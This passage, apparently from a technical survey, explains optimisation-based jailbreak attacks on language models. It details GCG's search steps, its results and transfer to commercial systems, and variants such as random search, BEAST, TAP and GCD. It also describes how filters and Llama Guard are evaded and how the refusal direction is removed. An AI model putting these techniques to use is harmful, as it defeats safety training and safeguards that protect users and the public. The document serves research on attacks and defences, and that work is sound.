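A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it is only one of many possible wordings and fits only one request. Targeting only the first word of agreement is too loose, because a suffix could then lower the loss with an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless. The method relies on the model usually continuing to comply once it has begun, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

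The choice of target also matters in prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to attack AI agents through the emails and documents they read. The attack worked better when the target was the agent confirming the attacker's instruction in plain language than when it was the exact software command, which is long and fails if a single character is wrong.

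### One step of the search

The attack starts with a suffix of arbitrary tokens, usually 20. Each step then works as follows:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the loss for every possible token at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, the attack shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. It makes 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy, it picks a position at random and puts a random token from that position's shortlist there.
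4. It runs the model on every copy and measures the actual loss.
5. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

For a vocabulary the size of Falcon's, the shortlists contain 5,120 of the 1.3 million possible swaps, and the attack tests about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps at each step.

| Attack | Change in one step | How the attack chooses the change | Tests alternatives on the model first |
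|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Every pixel, by $\epsilon$ | Sign of the gradient | No |
| PGD | Every pixel, by $\alpha$, followed by projection | Sign of the gradient | No |
| HotFlip | One character or token | Best estimate from the gradient | No |
| GCG | One token | Lowest measured loss among 512 candidates | Yes |

PGD doesn't need to test its steps because they are small and it recomputes the gradient after each one. A token swap can't be made smaller, so the gradient's estimate of how it changes the loss may be badly wrong. In the earlier example with three tokens, HotFlip would choose the swap with the lower estimated loss, but that swap raises the loss. If GCG tested both swaps, it would choose the other one, which lowers the loss.

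The exact test corrects ranking mistakes among the candidates it covers, but it can't recover a good token that the shortlist left out. It also doesn't guarantee progress, because the published algorithm replaces the current suffix with the best candidate even if that candidate has a higher loss than the current suffix. Attackers therefore keep a record of the best suffix found during the run.

AutoPrompt also tests its candidates, but it first picks one position and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

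As with GBDA, the model may split the finished text into different tokens from those the attack selected. Implementations of GCG therefore convert each candidate to text and back, and discard it if the tokens change. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes an exception when every candidate in a step fails this check.

### The cost of exact tests

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, which required 256,000 model evaluations to find a suffix of about 20 tokens. FGSM requires one gradient computation, and the PGD runs described earlier, with 100 steps and 20 starting points, require 2,000.

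Gradients account for less than 1% of GCG's total computation. Each gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so 500 gradients take about as much as 1,500 evaluations. A suffix meant to work on many requests takes more computation to find, because the attack has to test each candidate on every request. For 25 requests, the total could reach 6.4 million evaluations.

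Many researchers therefore use smaller budgets. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, about 8% of the original number of evaluations. Others have stopped after 25 steps. A low success rate from one of these smaller runs is weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate from a full run, although researchers would report both as results for GCG.

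### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, and used it to test attacks on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters. An attack succeeded in one test if the model output a given string exactly, and in another if it made a reasonable attempt to carry out an instruction. They also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 instructions, then tried it on 100 new ones.

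To find one suffix that works on several instructions, GCG adds up their losses and gradients. It starts with one instruction and adds another whenever the suffix works on all those included so far. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with all 25.

| Model | Attack | Exact string | One instruction | 25 instructions together | 100 new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
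| Vicuna | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG at making it follow harmful instructions. GCG was clearly better only when the attack had to produce an exact string or when the target was Llama 2. On Llama 2, a single suffix optimized across many instructions also worked better than suffixes optimized for one instruction each, possibly because the shared search used far more computation.

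Researchers often scored attacks by checking responses for refusal phrases, as Schwinn and colleagues did for their embedding attacks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which followed the procedure of Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of about 30 such phrases. Under this rule, an attack that produces a harmful answer still counts as a failure if the answer contains the word "illegal". When Tan and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model from 2024, they measured a success rate of 68.7% using refusal phrases and 39.9% when GPT-4o judged whether the responses were harmful.

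### Transfer to commercial models

The result that attracted most attention concerned models whose weights were not available. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. They then submitted the suffixes to commercial systems with 388 new instructions:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
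|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than this table for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). The PaLM 2 figures are hard to compare with the others because an attack counted as successful if the model complied in any of eight responses.

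Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes transferred well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. In image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. If so, the low success rates against Claude 2 don't show that it was more robust to an attack designed for it. Claude's chat interface also appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model.

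Longer optimisation could make transfer worse. In the run on four models, success on commercial systems rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the loss kept falling slowly. Longer optimisation may also explain why iterative attacks on images transfer poorly.

Suffixes can overfit to a request as well as to a model. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 suffixes, each optimised for one request, on other requests. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failures, worked on 71.3% of the other requests. The most transferable of these worked on 93.1%, more than any low-loss suffix. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, suffixes from ten steps of GCG transferred to new requests 30% of the time. Fifteen suffixes are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the decline that Zou and colleagues observed.

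### Attempts to reproduce the transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimisation with the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested the suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They produced three suffixes for each combination, used a more varied set of requests, and judged the responses with a separate classifier. They also subtracted the success rate without a suffix, so that models that already complied would not inflate the result.

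Some suffixes transferred to models such as MPT-7B-Chat, but on average they had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They note that the companies may have changed their systems since the original experiments.

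The resistant models had been trained on comparisons between better and worse responses, a method called preference optimisation. Models trained only to imitate safe responses were much easier to attack. Even when Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes directly on the larger Llama 2, the success rate rose by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on both versions of Llama 2 produced no harmful responses from either.

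Meade and colleagues leave open the possibility that effective suffixes exist, and Zou and colleagues had earlier reached an 84% success rate on new requests with the smaller Llama 2. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, but the variation between runs suggests that GCG often fails to find suffixes that exist.

Later studies also found that transfer depends strongly on the target. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) attacked five open-weight models and tested the adversarial tokens from each on the other four. Tokens from the other models worked on Vicuna for 52% to 73% of requests, but on Llama 2 for at most 1%. Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. The 2023 figures therefore apply to a particular group of models, several of them closely related, and are not a general rate of transfer.

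### Variants of GCG

Researchers have since modified almost every part of the algorithm, including the loss. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* replaces the fixed target sentence with an objective based on the meaning of the model's likely responses. This addresses a weakness of the original loss, which rewards the target opening even if a refusal follows. Another variant, AttnGCG, is also designed to shift the model's attention between parts of the prompt.

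Other successors changed how the attack picks candidates. *TAO-Attack*, described earlier, ranks tokens by direction before considering the length of the jump. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) changes how the attack chooses positions. HotFlip's estimate subtracts the current token's derivative from the replacement's. GCG ignores the current token's derivative because it is the same for every replacement at a given position, but it differs between positions. If it is positive, removing the current token contributes to a lower loss. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, the swaps that gave the lowest loss usually replaced tokens with a positive derivative. The modified attack therefore changes only the positions where the derivative is positive.

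Momentum and annealing address the search's tendency to get stuck. Momentum variants carry information over from earlier gradients, as Dong and colleagues did for images. Tan and colleagues proposed T-GCG, which borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a local minimum. Instead of always taking the best candidate, T-GCG chooses candidate $b$ with probability

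$$P(b) = \frac{\exp(-\Delta L_b / T)}{\sum_j \exp(-\Delta L_j / T)}$$

where $\Delta L_b$ is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest in the batch. At a very low temperature $T$, the attack almost always takes the best candidate. If a candidate's loss exceeds the best one by exactly $T$, the attack is about 37% as likely to choose it. T-GCG picks tokens for the shortlist in a similar random way.

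The gains were small. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by refusal phrases, an increase of about one standard deviation, and hardly changed when measured with GPT-4o. Doubling the setting that controls the temperature made the attack worse.

Most studies had also fixed the position of the adversarial tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised them as either a prefix or a suffix to the request, using 100 requests from AdvBench. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 7B (60% against 45%), while suffixes did better on Mistral 7B (94% against 71%). They then moved the optimised tokens to the other end of the prompt and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either position. This raised the success rate for prefixes on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time in their original position and 73% of the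 time when either position counted.

Two attempts should succeed more often than one regardless of where the tokens are placed, and the study did not compare moving a suffix with trying a second suffix. Still, an evaluation that tested only suffixes would have underestimated Qwen2.5's vulnerability.

The newest variant does without computing the gradient during the attack. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations, and used the prediction to draw up GCG's shortlist. The formula has to be fitted again for each model and type of request. With 25 steps per attack, the success rates were similar:

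| Model | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |

Predicted gradients gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. This speed-up is surprising if computing gradients accounts for less than 1% of the computation, so it may depend on the implementation.

The same study suggests that the exact test helps GCG tolerate errors in predicted gradients. Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients for a single FGSM step on the embeddings of Qwen2.5 3B, and the success rate fell from 24.5% to 11.6%. FGSM applies the gradient directly, so prediction errors affect the attack, while GCG can reject a bad candidate after testing it.

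### How informative the token gradient is

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how well GCG's gradient estimates predict the real effect of a swap. Its search uses the same estimates, but to find prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model, rather than to find jailbreaks. Such prompts help researchers work out what those features represent.

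At points in earlier GCG runs, 64 swaps were generated from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, then checked to see which improved the result. Tokens near the top of this ranking were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

They also tried tokens to which the language model assigned high probability in that position. Many of these were improvements even though the gradient ranked them low. Punctuation and formatting tokens were especially likely to be ranked low.

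An attack that made only the top-ranked swap, as HotFlip does, would therefore often make a swap that helps less than predicted. GCG is better suited to a noisy gradient because it needs only one very good swap among 512. This may also explain why Ben-Tov and Sharif found that replacing the gradient with random numbers weakened a variant of GCG only moderately.

Cardoso and colleagues also found that runs from the same starting prompt reached quite different final activations, with a median spread of 20% of the strongest activation in a reference collection of text. Starting from model-generated text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. A single run of GCG is therefore an unreliable measure of what the attack can achieve, and restarts are useful for the same reason as with PGD.

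### Beam search and random search

If testing does much of the work, an attacker might omit the gradient altogether. BEAST, introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), builds its suffix one token at a time:

1. Keep a fixed number of partial suffixes.
2. Extend each one with several tokens drawn from the model's own predictions of what comes next.
3. Measure the loss of every extended suffix and keep the best.
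4. Repeat until the suffix is long enough.

In experiments by Cardoso and colleagues (2024), BEAST kept 128 sequences and tried 32 extensions of each, so it chose among 4,096 candidates at every length. It saves computation by using the same forward pass to score a candidate and get the predictions for the next token. Cardoso and colleagues report that BEAST was 25 to 65 times faster than other optimisation attacks, including GCG.

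Unlike GCG, which can revise any position, BEAST never changes an earlier token. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, GCG found the stronger prompt for 56.4% and BEAST for the rest. The two methods tended to fail on different features, so Cardoso and colleagues combined them in ADAPT, which starts with a beam search and then swaps tokens, using the gradient to guide some of the swaps. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%.

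Random search is simpler. The attacker starts with any suffix, repeatedly replaces one or a few randomly chosen tokens with random alternatives, and keeps each change only if it lowers the loss. Square Attack uses the same principle on images. Random search over suffixes needs the probability of the target tokens but no weights or gradients, so it can also attack an online model that reveals those probabilities. Combined with carefully written prompts, it has succeeded against safety-trained models.

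Other black-box attacks don't need probabilities either. In TAP, one language model writes an attack, a second scores the target's response, and the first revises its most promising attempts. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG on 80 prompt-injection tasks in which the attack had to make an agent carry out an unauthorised action. Against Qwen3 4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation under a realistic compute budget.

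Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Their own gradient attack still succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds optimised protective text to the prompt, while their reinforcement-learning attack reached 98%.

### Unreadable suffixes and perplexity filters

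GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, with fragments of words, punctuation and several languages mixed together. This has led to the objection that a developer could simply filter them out. The usual filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, and lower probabilities give higher perplexity. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold.

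Such filters work well against ordinary GCG. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold so that 90% of ordinary user prompts would pass and the other 10% would be wrongly rejected. At that threshold, GCG's success rate fell from 68.75% to zero on Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.08% to zero on Mistral 7B.

But the original attack was not designed to produce readable text. An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss or propose more natural tokens. Turbal and colleagues did both in Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD). Like GCG, GCD tests many candidates, but it takes them from a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. With the perplexity filter in place, GCD succeeded on 97.92% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B and all requests to Mistral 7B.

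They then replaced the perplexity filter with Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts. GCG failed completely, but GCD still succeeded on 85.42% of requests on Qwen2.5 7B after they added the classifier's verdict to its loss. Zou and colleagues had argued in 2023, based on the history of image defences, that an attacker can target a detector and a model together.

The comparison between GCG and GCD is less reliable than the result for the filter. Turbal and colleagues used only 48 requests, limited each attack to an hour and used other language models to help select GCD's final prompts. They also compressed the target models to 4-bit numbers, which seems to harm GCG in particular. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 0% with compression and 25% without it.

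Readable attacks that rewrite a request to sound natural may also make it milder, so the attacker doesn't get what they wanted even if the model complies. GCG adds a suffix and leaves the original request unchanged.

The objection also depends on who controls the system. A company can filter every prompt sent to its chatbot, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. A researcher testing whether the model itself has learned to refuse would count a successful GCG suffix as a failure of the model, even if a filter would have stopped it.

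## Why simple attacks can be enough against language models

Random search uses neither gradients nor weights, yet it has broken safety-trained language models with tens of billions of parameters. Such a simple method can succeed only if the inputs that break these models are fairly easy to find. Any explanation must also account for why other short attacks have failed on much weaker models.

### Three meanings of "simple"

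A simple attack may have a short algorithm, use little computation or require little knowledge of the target. Many attacks are simple in only one or two of these ways:

| Attack | Algorithm | Computation on the target | What the attacker needs from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One formula | One gradient | Weights |
| GCG | Five repeated steps | About 256,000 evaluations in a full run | Weights |
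| Random search over a suffix | Three repeated steps | Often thousands of evaluations | Probability of a target token |
| Reusing a suffix from another model | Copying | One reply | Replies only |

A jailbreak with a very short algorithm can still take a lot of human labour, because an expert may have spent a long time refining its prompt.

### Brittleness and the case for simple attacks

A model is brittle if it fails under changes that should not matter. A harmful request is just as harmful with twenty meaningless tokens after it, so a model that refuses the plain request but answers the extended one is brittle. A model that answers both is unsafe but not brittle in this respect. A model that refuses the original request but answers a milder version may be behaving correctly. The answer format can also affect whether a model refuses. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026),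 requiring single-letter answers to questions about hazardous knowledge suppresses refusals.

For image classifiers, researchers have explained brittleness by near-linearity, among other causes. The case for simple attacks on language models has these premises:

1. One success proves that a vulnerability exists, so the attack does not have to be the best possible.
2. Successful inputs are common enough for a crude search to find one.
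3. Safety training controls only a narrow part of the model's computation.

A simple attack will reveal the vulnerability if successes are common and the attacker needs only one. The narrowness of safety training would explain why successes are common, and it implies that they will stay common until developers train models differently or add protection outside the model.

### One success is enough

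Suppose a model complies with a harmful request whenever the attacker's loss falls below 1. A search that lowers the loss to 0.9 then works as well as one that lowers it to 0.1. But if a search stops at 1.1, a better search might still have succeeded.

However, an evaluation can count an attack as successful when it was not. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. 39% of the responses contained none of the refusal phrases on their list, but two classifiers judged none of the responses harmful. An evaluation that only searched for those phrases would have counted that 39% as successful attacks.

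A single successful attack also shows little about how much an attacker can gain, so evaluators of leading models look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model.

### How common successful inputs are

If one prompt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who tries prompts blindly needs a thousand attempts on average. If only one in a trillion succeeds, blind search is impractical, but a search with feedback may still work. For example, a lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but 40 attempts are always enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. In an attack on a language model, the probability that the response begins with the target text gives similar feedback, because it can rise a little with each helpful change to the prompt, long before the model complies. The comparison is imperfect because the best token at one position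 depends on the tokens at the others.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) applied random search to the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Each prompt combined a harmful request with a hand-written template and a suffix of 25 tokens. The search changed a few neighbouring suffix tokens at a time and kept the change if it raised the probability of the target response's first token. A run could take up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts, though one restart was usually enough. The test used 50 requests, and a response counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score.

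The results for Llama 2 7B show how much each part contributed:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Template alone | 0% |
| Template and random search | 50% |
| Template and random search, starting from suffixes that worked on easier requests | 100% |

An earlier study had measured 54% for GCG on the same model. The full method also reached 100% on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, while the template alone was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack needed a different template for R2D2, which was trained to resist GCG, but then also succeeded on every request.

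Claude's API did not return token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not use random search. Instead, they reused prompts developed against other models or used a feature that let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. They report a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although around 20% of the judge's verdicts on Claude 2.1 were false positives.

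These results support a limited form of the second premise. The researchers had refined the template rule by rule on GPT-3.5 Turbo and adapted their approach to each family of models. Successful inputs were therefore common near a good starting point, but not necessarily among texts in general. The algorithm was short and needed no access to model weights, but the attack relied on considerable human knowledge of the targets.

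GCG's suffixes also suggest that successful inputs are common. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Although each suffix was optimised for a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

For newer models, the best public test of crude search is by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, divided known jailbreak techniques into 67 components and drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced attacker chose another 500. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. These are the results from July 2026, with cost estimates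 for the two strongest models from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

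About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sampling used no feedback from the models, so the second premise held for these two. The expert's combinations worked much more often, but mostly in the same areas. Random and expert success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and area.

For the other two models, none of the 1,000 draws succeeded, so with 95% confidence, universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.4% of combinations. With more than 100 million possible combinations, several hundred thousand could still work. The automatic evaluators missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failures, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and all other attacks that adapt to the target's responses or internal state, though they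 note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

### Text attacks that failed on Vicuna

In 2023, it seemed that safety-trained models might resist simple attacks altogether. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chat models produce specific toxic words in otherwise harmless conversations. The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The chat format then inserted its own markers before the reply, so the attacker never controlled the last tokens the model read before replying.

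They used GBDA and ARCA, a token-swap attack that generalises HotFlip and universal triggers. GPT-2 and their version of LLaMA had no safety training, while Vicuna was a version of LLaMA with training against toxic output:

| Model | ARCA, tokens before question | ARCA, tokens after question | GBDA, tokens before question | GBDA, tokens after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
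| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna appears robust in this table, but so does LLaMA when the adversarial tokens come before the question. LLaMA had no training to resist the attack, so at least in its case the attack must have failed for another reason, such as the difficulty of controlling a reply with tokens that are far from it.

Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They put many different token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text (a random million if there were too many to try) and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. They chose an output with a probability of about one in a million and ran each attack to find a sequence that caused it. Brute force had already solved every problem, but ARCA solved only 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA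 9.5%.

The test proved that the attacks miss solutions. But its targets were harmless words, and brute force took too much computation on models larger than GPT-2, so the test did not prove that adversarial text existed for Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues argued that attacks too weak for GPT-2 were unlikely to succeed on safety-trained models, which are harder to attack.

They also attacked models that accept images as well as text. One, Mini GPT-4, connects a vision network to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Ordinary PGD on the pixels, with at most 500 steps, made it produce the chosen toxic output every time. The attack also always succeeded on LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, two other models of this kind, and the changes to the images were small. Text attacks on Vicuna had failed at least 92% of the time.

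Adversarial images were easier to search for than adversarial text, and like the embedding attacks of Schwinn and colleagues, the image attack could give Vicuna embeddings that match no text. Its success therefore doesn't prove that text could have had the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. GCG confirmed this for jailbreaks on Vicuna later that year, although jailbreaking was a different task.

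The low success rates on Vicuna therefore mainly reflected the difficulty of the search rather than the robustness of the model. This also limits the case for simple attacks, since ARCA and GBDA have short algorithms too and often failed even where solutions existed.

Recent work also leaves it unclear whether attacks failed because the models were robust or because the searches were too weak. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models it studied, and used suffixes from another collection instead. Cakar and colleagues tried a relaxation attack on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, but it failed on the 12-billion-parameter version. They had little computing power and didn't test the attack on problems with known solutions, so either explanation is possible.

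### The first tokens of the reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) identifies a weakness in standard safety training, which teaches models to refuse mainly by changing the first few tokens of their replies. The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so training can change how a reply opens without changing how the model continues from a given opening.

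Suppose that, before safety training, a model agrees to a harmful request 90% of the time and, once it has agreed, gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. It then answers harmfully 81% of the time. If training lowers the rate of agreeing to 0.1% and changes nothing else, harmful answers fall to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker can make it start by agreeing, it will still give a harmful answer 90% of the time.

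This would explain why GCG can succeed by targeting only the opening of a reply, and why Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only one target token. Carlini and colleagues had also observed that once a model began its reply with harmful text, it usually continued that way without further interference.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied how an opening supplied by the attacker has this effect. Language models pass information between tokens through attention. Blocking early attention links from the reply to the supplied opening raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when blocking a similar amount of other attention. These links account for part of the effect, but most replies still contained no refusal when they were blocked.

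Other training methods can affect later parts of the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens throughout the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with the standard method, and the models became better at resisting attacks that supply the start of the reply. Shallowness therefore results from common training methods and is not inherent to language models.

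Models may also recognise harmful content long after they have stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal state at those points. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to distinguish from that state as they grew longer, but the model did not use this information to stop.

### The refusal direction

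At each layer, a language model represents every token by an activation, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that a single direction among these activations controls much of a chat model's tendency to refuse. The method averages the activations for harmful instructions, averages those for harmless ones, and subtracts:

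$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is this vector scaled to length 1, an activation $\mathbf{h}$ loses its component in that direction when

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

For example, if $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (1, 0)$, the result is (0, 4). The rest of the activation stays the same.

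Removing the direction at every layer and token prevented most refusals on a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. When Cakar and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 7B, two classifiers labeled 54% and 62% of its responses harmful, up from none.

Later work suggests refusal is narrow but has more than one dimension. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals in 11 categories and found a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions had similar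 effects on behaviour, but removing one left other components of refusal in place.

Controlling a model's activations is also much more powerful than controlling its input text. Cakar and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress the refusal direction instead of producing a target sentence. Their most effective version removed the listed refusal phrases from 91% of responses, but two classifiers judged only 1% and 9% of the responses harmful. These suffixes came from short runs of 200 steps. Still, a mechanism inside a model can be narrow without being easy for an attacker to reach through text.

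### How suffixes act inside a model

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how GCG's suffixes affect Gemma 2 2B. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention to the few template tokens that a chat application inserts between the user's message and the reply to mark the change of speaker. Blocking attention to other parts had much less effect.

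The suffix does more than make the model start with an affirmative word. When the researchers supplied an affirmative opening themselves and blocked the link again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed with most suffixes. In another test, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. This restored the jailbreak in most cases, without changing the text of the failed prompt.

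They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing in the later layers. Suffixes that contributed more also tended to work on more requests (correlation 0.55). This fits the evidence on the refusal direction, since a model may not refuse if little information about the request reaches the point where the reply begins.

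Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. On existing GCG prompts, it reduced the success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, and it lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most about 2 percentage points. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for suffixes that work in another way, and hand-written jailbreaks already depend less on this mechanism.

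### Leading models in late 2026

Evidence on how refusal works inside models comes mainly from small open-weight ones, and outsiders can't repeat these experiments on models with secret weights. A commercial chatbot is also more than a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a layered approach that combines model training with blocking safeguards and monitoring. An attacker must get past every layer that applies to a request.

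Layered safeguards can make successful inputs much rarer even if the model's own refusals remain shallow. If an attack gets past each of three safeguards 20% of the time, and the safeguards fail independently, it gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. In practice the safeguards may fail on the same inputs, and an attacker can optimise against several of them together, as Turbal and colleagues did with GCD. But closed systems also give the attacker less feedback. The attacker can't tell from a blocked response how close the attempt came to success, and without token probabilities can't measure the small improvements that guide a search.

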